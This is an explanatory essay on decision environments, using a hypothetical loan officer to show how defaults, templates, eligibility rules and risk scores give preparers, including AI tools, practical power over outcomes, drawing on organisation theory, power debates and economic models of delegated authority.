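# Decision environments: how defaults, summaries and risk scores move practical power away from the final decision

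## What surrounds a decision

A decision environment is everything a person faces when making a decision: the options, the information about them, any recommendation, what happens if she does nothing, the time she has, and how hard it is to depart from what others prepared. Managers, clerks, lawyers and software designers build most of it before she sees it. Organisation theorists, behavioural economists, legal scholars and computer scientists have each studied part of it, usually under different names. Their shared puzzle about power is that a person can hold the full right to decide, and use it every day, while the people who arrange her options and information determine most of the outcomes. This does not always happen, since some decision-makers ignore what others prepared. Good preparation also often leads to better decisions than a person would reach unaided.

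### One file out of sixty

A hypothetical loan officer signs 60 applications in an eight-hour day, so she has at most eight minutes for each. Every file reaches her with a score, a half-page summary and an outcome already selected on the screen. She always has full authority to approve a loan that the bank's system marks for refusal or refuse one that it marks for approval.

One of today's files belongs to a self-employed carpenter who wants $20,000 for a van. At intake, he fills in an online form with boxes for an employer's name and a monthly salary, and one labelled "other income", where he enters a yearly average. The bank's product team designed those boxes years ago for salaried customers. His income peaks every summer, but the form has no place to record that. Unless somebody phones him, nobody who handles the file later can take it into account.

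The bank then applies eligibility rules written by its credit committee. These filter out some applications, such as those from people with a recent bankruptcy, and the loan officer never learns that these people applied. The rules also determine the option set, which is the alternatives that reach the decision-maker out of all those possible. For the carpenter, the screen offers "approve" and "decline". The bank could also offer a smaller loan, or the same loan with a guarantor, but the committee reserves those for existing customers. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), a paper on autonomous software agents, distinguishes this power to select options from the power to act on them, and argues that selection can be decisive even when someone else can veto every action.

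A statistical model then produces a risk score, a number or category for how likely an outcome is. The carpenter's score is 12 percent, the estimated chance that he will fall three months behind on payments within two years. The bank's analysts chose "three months", "two years" and the past loans from which they built the model. Other choices could have given him a higher or lower score than his neighbour. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), authority often begins at this point, before any final decision, when need turns into a predicted cost and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. How much authority is exercised at this stage in a given bank has to be measured.

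The file runs to 40 pages of bank statements and tax returns. Software condenses it to half a page, using a template from the operations department that puts payment history at the top. The template describes the carpenter's record on an earlier loan as "missed 2 of 36 payments", though it could equally have said "paid 34 of 36 on time". Presenting the same facts differently can lead to different choices, an effect called framing. The summary also leaves out the signed contracts for next year's work, which are on page 31 of the file.

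The credit committee also has a rule to decline above 10 percent. The system applies it, displays "recommended: decline" and ticks "decline" in the outcome field. The loan officer can accept this by signing. If she wants to override it (depart from the recommendation or default), she has to change the field and type a paragraph of reasons, which takes five of her eight minutes. The screen's designer made overriding take this extra work, perhaps without thinking of it as a burden.

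The final act is the signature, which is formally binding. Until she signs, the carpenter has neither a loan nor a refusal, and she alone decides which he gets. But her branch manager set the daily quota, which gives her eight minutes for each file. She can still use that time to turn to page 31, or to call the carpenter and ask about his summers, but if she takes longer, she has less time for somebody else's file.

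### Prediction, recommendation, default

Preparation is all the work done on the file before the signature: collecting, filtering, scoring, summarising, ranking and pre-filling. A preparer is the person, organisation or system that does this work or sets its rules, so the credit committee is a preparer even though it never opens the carpenter's file. The loan officer is the reviewer, the person who performs the final act on prepared material. She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide.

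Practical power is the degree to which changing one party's input would change the outcome, regardless of who has the right to decide. Suppose that moving the committee's threshold from 10 to 15 percent would change nine of the day's 60 outcomes, while replacing the officer would change two. The committee then has more practical power over those files than the officer, even though it signs none of them. If the two numbers were reversed, the officer would have more practical power, but her formal authority would be the same.

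People often confuse predictions with recommendations because screens tend to show them side by side. "Twelve percent" is a prediction, and the bank can check its accuracy by waiting two years. The bank can't check "decline" this way, because a recommendation proposes an action and is neither true nor false. Turning the prediction into a recommendation requires a rule, and that rule includes a value judgement.

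Suppose a bank earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on one that fails. At a 10 percent risk of failure, the expected gain (0.9 × $1,000) equals the expected loss (0.1 × $9,000), so a bank that counts only its own money sets its cutoff there. If it lent to the carpenter, whose risk is 12 percent, it would lose $200 on average. If a public lender with the same gains and losses also counted $500 of harm whenever it turned away somebody who would have repaid, its cutoff would be a little above 14 percent and it would approve the carpenter. The two lenders accept the same prediction but disagree about how much weight to give a wrongful refusal, and the loan officer can't see that disagreement from the word "decline".

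*Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) defines a default as the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. A default need not reflect anyone's opinion about what is best. For example, a computer's screen saver comes on after some number of minutes because the manufacturer had to pick a number. A recommendation can also be made without setting a default. The bank could display "recommended: decline" above an empty outcome field and make the officer fill it in, which Thaler and colleagues call required choice. In the carpenter's file, the default is also the recommendation. Thaler and colleagues expect a default to have a stronger influence when it looks like the recommended course.

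Doing nothing can have different results at different steps. If the loan officer signs without changing the outcome field, the carpenter gets a refusal, but if she doesn't sign, he waits. Thaler and colleagues point out that every point in a system of choices needs a rule for what happens when the chooser does nothing, so each step in the file has its own default.

In an American dispute described in the same chapter, both sides accepted that parents could decide but fought over the default. The No Child Left Behind Act required school districts to give students' contact details to military recruiters, and allowed parents to object. The district of Fairport, New York, read this as permission to withhold the details unless a parent agreed to release them. The Departments of Defense and Education insisted that districts release them unless a parent refused. Parents who replied to the district's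 letter would get their choice under either reading, so the dispute affected only those who did not reply.

### Simon: decisions have premises

The idea that organisations steer people by preparing their decisions is older than the software. Its main source is Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist who wrote *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Economists of the time mostly treated a firm as one all-knowing, profit-maximising entrepreneur. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978), published when he won the Nobel prize, Simon replaced this entrepreneur with several cooperating decision-makers, each with limited knowledge and personal and social ties.

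Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described his starting point, a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's recreation facilities, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two heads seemed to agree about the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on play supervision. Each man reasoned well enough from his own view of what a playground was. The public works administrator saw a physical facility, a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw a place where children played together under adult guidance.

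Simon describes a decision as a conclusion that somebody draws from premises. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a lecture note on the book, distinguishes factual premises, which concern how things are, from value premises, which concern what ought to be. Simon's example is a park foreman who chooses between cutting grass, planting and mending roads. His budget and unit costs are facts, while the standards of appearance and cleanliness he must meet are values that other people set beforehand. In the loan file, the 12 percent is a factual premise, and the weight given to a wrongful refusal is a value premise that the officer receives as part of a recommendation.

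Simon treated the premise, rather than the whole decision, as the proper unit of analysis. An organisation can shape decisions without ordering each one. It can train its people, write standard procedures, or control which reports reach which desk, and then let people reach their own conclusions. In a passage that the philosopher Daniel Little quotes in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), Simon grants that a definite person has final responsibility for a decision, but holds that its components trace back through formal and informal channels to many others.

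Simon saw this as necessary rather than sinister. People cannot know all the alternatives or work out all the consequences, so somebody has to simplify the problem. He described large modern organisations as machinery for coping with those limits, and thought administrators should design each person's environment so that she comes as close as practicable to a rational decision, judged by the organisation's goals. On this view the half-page summary is helpful, because forty raw pages and eight minutes to read them would probably serve the carpenter worse.

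Little thinks this is too optimistic. Simon praised the planning of a British battleship after the First World War as a case where every kind of expertise informed the decision, unhindered by lines of authority. Little offers a counterexample from the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann interfered with Patrick Blackett's effort to put British anti-submarine warfare on a scientific basis. The criticism is fair as far as the book goes, though Simon himself supplied some of the evidence for it. He and a colleague, Dearborn, examined how executives had read the same business case. Those from sales and accounting identified a sales problem, while those from manufacturing identified a problem of internal organisation. This is one exercise from one casebook, but it bears directly on anybody who writes summaries for a living. In the lecture, Simon also concedes that self-interest and "power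 drives" can influence which goals people set for themselves when the larger goal is vague.

Simon's picture, in which somebody arranges the premises on purpose, does not fit every case. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on the common roots of organisation theory and artificial intelligence, contrasts it with a 1991 study by Burgelman of the chip maker Intel, where internal rules and processes had changed the company's strategy long before management formally decided to change it. Nobody at the top had prepared that decision. On a smaller scale, the boxes on the carpenter's form shape his chances even though the people who drew them had no view about carpenters.

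### Choosing lunch and judging applicants

The other root of the subject is choice architecture, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced in their 2008 book *Nudge* for the way options are arranged and presented to a person who chooses. Their standard example is a school cafeteria whose director discovers that the placement of dishes affects what children eat. She could arrange the food to make the children healthier, to make money, or at random, but any arrangement will influence their choices, whether she wants it to or not. Thaler and colleagues add that most choice architects do not realise that they are choice architects.

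*Beyond Nudges*, a later paper, divides the architect's tools into those that determine what to present and those that determine how to present it. This distinction fits the bank quite well. The eligibility rules determine what the loan officer can choose, and the template determines how the carpenter appears to the officer.

Other parts of this literature apply less well to decisions about other people, because it mostly studies people choosing for themselves, like the child who eats the lunch she picks. The aim, in the words of Thaler and colleagues, is to help people make better choices "as judged by themselves", which gives the choice architect a standard, however hard it may be to apply. That standard is missing when an official or a professional decides about somebody else. A loan officer's later satisfaction with a refusal is little evidence of whether it was a good decision. The carpenter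 who applied for the loan and the bank may judge the refusal by different standards, and the law may set a third.

The loan officer's reasons for going along also differ from the saver's. A saver may stay in the default pension plan out of laziness or distraction, whereas the officer may follow a recommendation because she works for whoever prepared it. Simon described employment as a willingness to let the employer determine one's behaviour within some zone of acceptance, and an officer who signs what the credit committee recommends may simply be doing her job as she understands it. But she also has training and sees thousands of files, while the saver picks a pension once. She is therefore well placed to notice if the score is regularly wrong about carpenters, provided that somebody tells her how the loans turned out. So findings about shoppers and savers are a reason to look for similar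 effects among judges, doctors and caseworkers, but they are weak evidence of how large those effects are.

### Cheap preparation

Simon was also an early AI researcher. He took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, and with Allen Newell he built the General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs. *Making Choices Rational* connects the two halves of his career: he expected computers to help members of organisations decide more rationally by giving them relevant information, not just more of it.

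Software can now do much of what he hoped for at low cost, and this changes how the loan officer spends her day. Suppose a clerk needs 40 minutes to read a file and write the half-page. Sixty files take 40 hours, so the bank must employ five clerks for every officer, and their wages limit how much preparation it can afford. A language model that writes the same half-page in seconds removes that limit. It can also draft the reasons for a refusal, or rank all 60 files by urgency. The officer still reads no faster than before. If the bank responds by sending her 120 files, she has four minutes for each instead of eight.

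Cheap preparation could also help her. The same software could search the 40 pages for whatever contradicts the summary and show her the contracts on page 31, which no bank would have paid a sixth clerk to do. Whether it does depends on the bank's instructions. Five clerks leave out different things, but a template repeats the same omission 60 times a day, so those instructions matter more than any clerk's habits did.

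## Formal authority and practical power

The bank's rules name the loan officer as the person who signs, so anyone can look up her formal authority. Finding out who has practical power takes a real or imagined experiment that changes only how the file is prepared and keeps the carpenter, his finances and the officer the same. For example, the summary could open with the signed contracts from page 31. If the officer would then approve the loan, the people who wrote the summary template had practical power over it. They had none over this loan if she would decline either way, however much work they put into the file.

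The matching test for the officer is to give the same prepared file to another officer with the same authority and see whether the outcome changes. Both tests can change the outcome for the same file. A cautious officer might decline on the short summary but approve after reading about the contracts, while a bolder colleague would approve on either version. The outcome then depends on both the template and which officer is on duty, so two parties can each have a lot of practical power over the same loan.

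The result depends on which alternatives the test allows. The operations department could reverse almost any approval by inventing a bankruptcy, but that would only show that false information can change a decision. The test should compare versions that a competent and honest preparer could have made from the same 40 pages.

A reversed decision in one file is also weak evidence, because the same officer might decide differently on Monday and on Friday. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a blogger who builds AI tools in government, raises this problem for policymaking. Different people already draw different conclusions from the same material, so a different conclusion after software is introduced does not prove that people have lost control. A better test is whether the distribution of outcomes shifts across many files.

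### Persuasion, manipulation, delegation, automation

Suppose the credit committee sends the officer a memo explaining, with figures, why irregular income predicts missed payments. She finds it convincing and declines the carpenter. The committee has changed the outcome by giving her reasons that she could have rejected. In *Power*, the political theorist Lukes (2005) asks whether rational persuasion is a form of power and is inclined to answer both yes and no. The persuader causes her to act differently, yet she accepts the reasons for herself, and he sees no way to resolve the conflict. A rough check is to change only the memo's layout. If moving a paragraph from page one to page three reverses her decision, the reasons alone cannot explain her choice.

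Manipulation is narrower than practical power. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) treat manipulation as a kind of force, because its target has no real choice about what to do. In a later book, which Lukes quotes, they add that the target does not recognise where the demand comes from or exactly what it is. This describes somebody who hides what they want, so it does not fit the people who drew up the carpenter's form. Nor does it fit a bank that publishes its template and threshold and still determines most outcomes.

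Openly agreed delegation transfers the right to decide. If the bank's board authorises the credit committee to refuse loans on its own signature, the committee has both formal authority and practical power, and the loan officer has neither. Full automation involves no reviewer. The bank's eligibility rules already work this way, because nobody signs the refusals they produce. The bank could still truthfully claim that an officer decides every application that reaches her.

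### The clerk who sorts the minister's letters

A hypothetical minister receives 200 letters a day, and her clerk shows her ten. She reads all ten carefully and rejects his draft reply about half the time. The clerk also settles what happens to the other 190, and if he picked a different ten, she would spend the day on other people's problems. Anyone who studied only the ten letters she saw would miss this and conclude that he has little influence. The test detects this influence only if the "file" that stays fixed is everything that arrived at the ministry, rather than what reached her desk.

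How much of this power belongs to the clerk depends on how he chooses. If the minister told him to show her anything from a hospital, much of the power is hers, because changing her instruction would change the ten letters. If he picks at random, he determines which citizens get an answer but cannot steer policy. If he holds back complaints about a programme he helped to design, the ministry never discusses whether the programme is failing, and no document records a decision to avoid the subject.

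American political scientists argued over the same problem in the 1960s. Robert Dahl had studied decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, recording who proposed the winning option, who vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals failed. Different people prevailed on different issues, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method could detect power only where people made decisions. It missed "nondecision-making", their term for confining decisions to "safe" issues. If a grievance never reaches the city council, for example, there is no winner or loser to record. Stone (2006) credits them with a third way between Dahl's view and that of writers who thought a small elite was in charge.

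Their critics replied that nobody can observe an event that did not happen. According to Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz then gave some ground by holding that nondecisions are themselves observable decisions, and that a researcher must find somebody with a grievance, voiced or hidden, before calling an apparent consensus false. Lukes thinks they conceded too much. He argues that an organisation's routines can exclude an issue without anybody choosing to exclude it, and that people may have no grievance because they cannot imagine an alternative. In his view, the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising. The carpenter is unlikely to complain that the bank never offered him a smaller loan if he does not know that existing customers can get one.

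To say that contented people are victims of power, Lukes has to say what they would want if they knew better, which he calls their real interests. Nelson Polsby, who shared Dahl's approach, had already objected that such a method lets the analyst accuse anyone who disagrees with him of false consciousness. Lukes answers that the people concerned must identify their own interests by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, which is difficult to arrange for a whole city. The clerk's case is easier, provided that the ministry keeps its letters, because somebody can show the minister the other 190.

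These writers' definitions of power are also narrower than the counterfactual test. For Bachrach and Baratz, one person has power over another only if their values conflict and the other complies for fear of losing something he values more. They imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he believes soldiers should obey sentries, the sentry has exercised no power, since the man would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. Lukes requires a conflict of interests but not a threat, and where interests do not conflict, he speaks of influence.

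The clerk cannot threaten the minister and may want exactly what she wants, so much of his effect on her decisions would not count as power by either standard. Practical power is a broader idea that applies whether or not anyone's interests suffer. An analyst can therefore find out who determines the outcomes first, and then ask whether the arrangement is harmful. The disadvantage is that the word "power" can suggest a wrong where there is none.

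### The adviser who is always right

Suppose an honest analyst joins the bank. For every file, he recommends what the officer would have decided after a full day reading the 40 pages. She learns this and signs whatever he sends her.

If the officer did a full day's reading herself instead of relying on the analyst, no outcome would change, so by this comparison he only saves her time. However, if he reversed one of his recommendations, the outcome would change, because she no longer checks them. He could determine every loan, but he never uses that ability to get a result she would have rejected.

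If an officer approves every recommendation an analyst makes, that record alone cannot show which of them is in charge. Bachrach and Baratz discuss a president who sends Congress only the bills that most lawmakers will like. Congress enacts all of them, but this hardly shows that he has power over it, since he has fitted his proposals to its wishes. They call this the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. The analyst may likewise be fitting his recommendations to the officer's wishes. A change in her priorities would show whether he is. If she starts to worry more about wrongful refusals and he changes his recommendations accordingly, she is in charge. If his recommendations stay the same and she keeps signing them, the practical power is his.

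The honest analyst would follow her wishes, so she remains in control as long as he stays honest, accurate and responsive. But she has stopped reading the files, so she cannot tell if that changes. An economic model from 1997 suggests that not reading them may still be sensible.

### Why good preparation gets less checking

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal, who has formal authority, and an agent must choose one of at least three projects or none. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that neither would want to pick blindly.

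The principal and the agent can both investigate the projects. The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, and raising either probability takes effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is the congruence between their aims and lies between 0 and 1. She accepts because αB is better than nothing and overruling him would mean picking blindly. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

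The agent's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that he is informed and she is not. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her effort. When she becomes informed, she gains B but gives up the eαB she would have expected from relying on him. Her marginal return to effort is therefore B(1 − αe), and she increases her effort until its marginal cost reaches that amount.

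Now take α = 0.9, so that the two mostly want the same things, and let the cost of her effort be BE²/2. This cost function is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy. Her marginal cost is then BE, and setting it equal to B(1 − αe) gives E = 1 − αe. Suppose that software or training raises the agent's chance of being informed from 0.5 to 0.95:

| | Agent informed half the time (e = 0.5) | Agent almost always informed (e = 0.95) |
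|---|---|---|
| Principal becomes informed and chooses (E) | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Agent's proposal prevails | 0.225 | 0.81 |
| Nothing happens | 0.225 | 0.04 |
| Principal's payoff after effort | 0.60B | 0.87B |

Her formal authority is the same in both columns. She checks far less in the second because the preparation is better. On these assumptions, checking more would leave her worse off, and at the old rate of 0.55 her payoff would be only 0.78B. An outsider who saw her approve four out of five proposals unexamined might still accuse her of neglecting her job.

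The agent's share of decisions also overstates the principal's loss of control. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. The principal would then have chosen differently in a tenth of the cases where the agent's proposal prevails. After the improvement, his proposal prevails in 81 percent of decisions, but she would have chosen differently in only about 8 percent of all decisions, up from about 2 percent at first.

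Checking can also decline for worse reasons. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates more real authority. If a heavier workload doubles the principal's cost of checking while e stays at 0.5, E falls to 0.275 and the agent's share rises to 36 percent, although his work is no better. The loan officer would be in this position if the bank sent her 120 files a day instead of 60. Getting involved late has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they first see it when it is submitted.

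In the full model, the agent also responds to the principal, investigating more when she is less likely to overrule him. When she checks less, he investigates more, which leads her to check even less, until both reach a stable level of effort. A busy principal therefore loses some control but gains a harder-working agent, and Aghion and Tirole find that her payoff could rise or fall overall.

The agent may not want to make checking easier, however. Suppose he gets a benefit b from his own favourite project and 0.9b, on average, from the principal's. If helping her investigate took him little effort, he would gain from it only while his own chance of being informed, e, was below 0.9. At e = 0.5 he often has nothing to propose, and her favourite is much better for him than doing nothing. At e = 0.95 he nearly always has a proposal, so helping her would mainly raise the chance that she replaces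 it with her own favourite. By this reasoning, a well-informed preparer of loan summaries would have little motive to put page references next to each claim.

Two assumptions make the principal's trust safer in the model than in a bank. First, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas a scoring system typically displays a number for every applicant, including those unlike anyone in its data. Second, the principal knows α and e. If e were 0.95 and she believed α was 0.9 when it was really 0.5, she would check too little and get 0.54B instead of the 0.61B she would get if she knew the true value. In practice, someone has to find out whether the preparer deserves her trust, and a principal who rarely checks collects little evidence about it.

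### Giving the last word to a person or a machine

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt this model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether an organisation should give the final decision to a person or to an AI system. The principal no longer investigates projects herself. She has an AI that finds her favourite project with probability E, without effort, and an employee who must work to find a project and whose aims differ somewhat from hers. She decides in advance whether the AI or the employee will choose when both have found a project.

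If the AI has the last word, the employee's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so he works less, and the economists worry that he will "fall asleep at the wheel". He works harder when he has the last word, because his own findings always prevail. Athey concludes, in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), that organisations need to change how they motivate people once AI does part of their jobs.

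Even with final authority, though, he can always fall back on the AI's recommendation, and the better it is, the less he gains from investigating. His incentive has the same form as the principal's in Aghion and Tirole's model, with the roles exchanged. Suppose that the AI's choice is worth 0.9 as much to him as his own and that effort is as burdensome to him as it was to the principal in the table. Raising the AI's reliability from 0.5 to 0.95 then cuts his chance of being informed from 0.55 to 0.145. At the higher reliability, the AI's recommendation prevails 81 percent of the time, even though he still has final authority. A loan officer with a very good scoring system could be in the same position.

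The principal in this model can even do better with a worse AI. In one simple version, with α = 0.9, the employee always finds an acceptable project when there is no AI, and the principal gets 0.9B. If she introduces an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and gives it final authority, the employee's effort falls so much that she gets only 0.84B. The AI has to be right about 89 percent of the time before she does as well with it as without it. The example is extreme, since real employees miss things even when they work alone, but it shows how an accurate tool can lower the quality of the decisions people make with it.

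Athey and colleagues derive four types of AI from this trade-off. A "replacement" AI is nearly perfect and should decide by itself. An "augmentation" AI advises a person who makes the final decision and whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves. An "unreliable" AI makes the final decision, but the organisation deliberately makes it worse than it could be so that people keep working. An "antagonistic" AI advises a person, and the organisation biases it towards options that person dislikes so that he investigates to avoid them. A bank is unlikely to announce that it uses either of the last two, but both follow from the assumptions. They imply that a bank can't choose a scoring system on accuracy alone if it also wants its officers to read the files.

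### The argument for looking beyond the signature

The case for studying decision environments runs as follows:

1. Outcomes depend on what reaches the decider.
2. Preparers determine what reaches her.
3. Deciders seldom undo what preparers have done.
4. So preparers hold practical power over outcomes.
5. So analysis and accountability should cover the environment as well as the final act.

Outcomes depend on what reaches the decider. benjosaur gives the example of a government that asks the public about a proposed law and then has staff or software label the replies by theme. Several labellings may be reasonable, and each could give officials a different idea of what the public thinks and therefore of which policies are realistic.

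The counterfactual test does not need a neutral labelling, because it compares two defensible labellings with each other. This answers a sceptic who says that any labelling would have influenced the officials, so it means little that this one did, and that there is no unbiased version to measure it against. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* likewise denies that the options people face are ever a neutral menu. If officials choose the same policy under both labellings, the labelling did not matter this time. If they choose different policies, whoever picked the labels made a choice that mattered and can reasonably be asked to explain it.

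Another difficulty with the claim that preparers determine what reaches the decider is that every decision environment has a further cause. A clerk fills in the summary, but the operations department wrote the template, perhaps to satisfy a regulator, on software that a vendor had configured for another bank. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, a proposal he has not yet tested in practice, Shariff (2026) argues that AI agents move leverage to whoever sets their objectives and permissions. Those people are also constrained by managers and budgets. If the chain of causes never ends, stopping at the preparer seems arbitrary.

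One way to stop tracing causes further back is to ask who could have changed the preparation at the time without anybody else's permission. This usually identifies several people. For example, the product team could have redrawn the boxes on the form, and the credit committee could have moved the threshold. The chain of causes shows that many people hold power, but this does not mean that preparers have none. The loan officer's training and quota also came from somebody else, yet few people conclude that she decides nothing.

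Sometimes, though, the objection succeeds. Lukes argues that the way an organisation works can keep issues out of sight without anyone deciding to, and Intel's unplanned change of strategy is probably a similar case. In such cases the environment matters a great deal, but nobody in particular has set it. Looking for the person responsible would be a waste of time, and it would be more useful to give somebody the job of setting it from now on.

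Most of the argument's force depends on the claim that deciders seldom undo what preparers have done. This is an empirical claim that no model can establish. With the numbers above, the principal makes her own choice 55 percent of the time when the agent is mediocre and 14.5 percent of the time when he is excellent. In Aghion and Tirole's general model, she also checks more when the stakes are higher. The claim could be true of a loan officer with eight minutes per file but not of a surgeon who has a week to study one patient's scans.

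The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants could see an AI's predictions. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. So people can check less and still not follow the advice. Fact-checkers in an online study also have less at stake than most officials, and they have no boss who prepared the file. The claim therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of preparation and each kind of decision-maker.

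Records of how often a reviewer agrees with a preparer are poor evidence for or against the claim. A reviewer who signs everything may have an excellent analyst who follows her wishes, and a minister who rejects half her clerk's drafts may still never see the letters that matter. If the claim holds in some setting, it follows fairly directly that preparers there have practical power, as long as they could have prepared the file differently. They have less of it if they shape everything to what the reviewer will accept.

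The argument for accountability also needs the premise that people who determine outcomes should answer for them. Some would resist this because the shift of power often improves decisions. In the worked example, the principal's payoff rose from 0.60B to 0.87B as her share of the choices fell. If preparation helps her this much, investigating the preparers may seem to discourage good work.

Schrage and Kiron welcome the shift. They advise firms to design decision environments deliberately and to use AI to generate and rank the options that managers see. They were writing in a series that MIT Sloan Management Review produced with Tata Consultancy Services, a technology company with a commercial interest in such projects. They expect the power to shape decision environments to matter more than the power to make individual decisions. One of their examples is the drug company Sanofi, which uses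 AI to help leaders abandon weak projects on which they have already spent heavily. At another drug company, an AI system first had practical power, through the alternative revenue forecasts it offered finance managers. It eventually became more accurate without the managers than with them, and the company gave it formal authority to set the projections.

Their evidence is mostly company examples and executives' accounts, without comparison groups, so it does not establish how much these systems improve decisions. Even where outcomes improve, they want executives to answer for the quality of the environments they create as well as for the resulting decisions. The model supports this, because the principal gains from checking less only if she is right about how closely the preparer's aims match her own. If she no longer checks most files herself, it makes sense for someone else to check a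 sample.

A more serious worry is that responsibility may vanish when it is spread over many people. Bachrach and Baratz noticed a related problem with power. A farmer who sells a thousandth of a percent of the wheat supply affects its price in some sense, as General Motors affects the price of cars, but anyone who counts both as powerful will find power widely dispersed everywhere. Similarly, if the form's designers, the analysts, the committee, the vendor and the branch manager all share responsibility for refusing the carpenter, each can point to the others, and the blame may fall on the officer because her name is on the decision.

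Measuring degrees of power helps show how much each person has to explain. If the committee's threshold affects more outcomes than which officer handles a case, the committee has more to explain, though the officer still has to answer for what she signed. A bank can also name one person for each stage who can change it and must justify how it works. The person who answers for the template, for example, should be able to rewrite it. Finding somebody who will accept the blame is not enough, because, as benjosaur points out, an official could meet that requirement by saying that he does not make the decisions but is happy to be blamed for them.

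## Defaults

When a loan officer opens a carpenter's file, the outcome field is already set to "decline". If the bank set it to "approve" instead, his finances, his score and her authority would stay the same, but she would probably approve some applications that she now refuses. How many depends on why people stay with defaults.

Psychologists have proposed three reasons why people keep defaults. First, departing from a default takes effort. The officer has to type her reasons, and working out what she thinks about the carpenter may be harder than typing them. Second, she may read the default as advice. If the credit committee's rule selects "decline", she can reasonably suppose that the committee thinks refusal is best and knows something she doesn't. Third, she may measure gains and losses from the default. Approving the carpenter feels like taking on a new risk if the field reads "decline",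 but declining him feels like taking away a loan he already has if it reads "approve". People tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, which favours keeping whichever answer is already selected.

### Eighteen light bulbs

To separate these reasons, *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) tested a choice in which switching took almost no effort. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. One group was told that the bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total, and the other that they were efficient fluorescent bulbs and cost $54. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 44 percent of the group with incandescent bulbs chose to keep them, while only 20 percent of the group with fluorescent bulbs chose to switch to incandescent.

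People who thought the contractor wanted them to keep the bulbs did not keep them more often, although they should have if they had taken the default as advice. In a second experiment, the researchers timed the choices of 126 people, because someone who keeps a default to save mental effort should decide quickly. The faster half kept the default 57 percent of the time and the slower half 62 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

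The order of people's thoughts predicted their choices much better. When participants listed their reasons, those favouring the bulbs they already had tended to come earlier and more often. Dinner and colleagues explain that the reasons that come to mind first make opposing ones harder to recall. A third experiment tested this by telling people which reasons to list first. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people started with reasons for it, but by only 7 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when they started with reasons for the alternative.

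This suggests a simple remedy for the bank, which could ask the officer to note one reason for approving before it shows her the ticked box. But the choices were hypothetical, and a contractor has no authority over a homeowner. Advice would probably matter more to an employee who knows that her employer ticked the box. Dinner and colleagues also expect the three reasons to vary in importance between settings, with effort mattering most when the choice itself is difficult.

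### The same files, 30 or 70 percent approved

Effort is the easiest reason to model. Suppose the officer reads every file and correctly judges the net value of approving it. These values are spread evenly from −10 to +10. Departing from the default takes effort that she weighs at 4 in the same units.

If refusal is the default, the reviewer approves only files with a value above 4. The range from 4 to 10 covers 6 of the 20 units, so she approves 30 percent of the files. If approval is the default, she refuses only files with a value below −4, also 30 percent, so she approves 70 percent. The reviewer and the files are the same in both cases, and she is free to reverse any outcome, but whoever sets the default still determines the outcome for the 40 percent of files with a value between −4 and 4.

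| Cost of departing | Approved when refusal is the default | Approved when approval is the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

As the effort of reversing the default falls to zero, so does the difference, and she approves exactly the half of the files that are worth approving. This holds only if effort is her only reason for keeping the default. An officer who takes the tick as advice changes her estimate of the file's value, so the default would influence her even if reversing it took no effort. With the light bulbs, for example, the default still mattered even though swapping them took almost no effort.

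In *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, Felder and Abbasi (2025) use a general version of the model, which they credit to Abadie and Gay. If F(x) is the share of cases with a value below x, and c is the cost of departing from the default, then switching the default changes the outcome in a share F(c) − F(−c) of cases. For the loan files, F(4) is 0.7 and F(−4) is 0.3, which gives the same 40 percent. The formula also shows that a high cost isn't enough for the default to affect outcomes. If every file had a value below −5 or above 5, the default would decide none of them at a cost of 4.

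The officer leaves a wrong default alone only when correcting it is worth less than 4. When a saver makes this kind of choice, he weighs his own trouble against his own money, so the default decides only the cases that matter least to him. The loan officer, however, weighs five minutes of her time against a carpenter's van. A loan worth 3 to the bank may be worth far more to the carpenter, who would gladly make the correction himself.

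### Pensions: more savers, less extra saving

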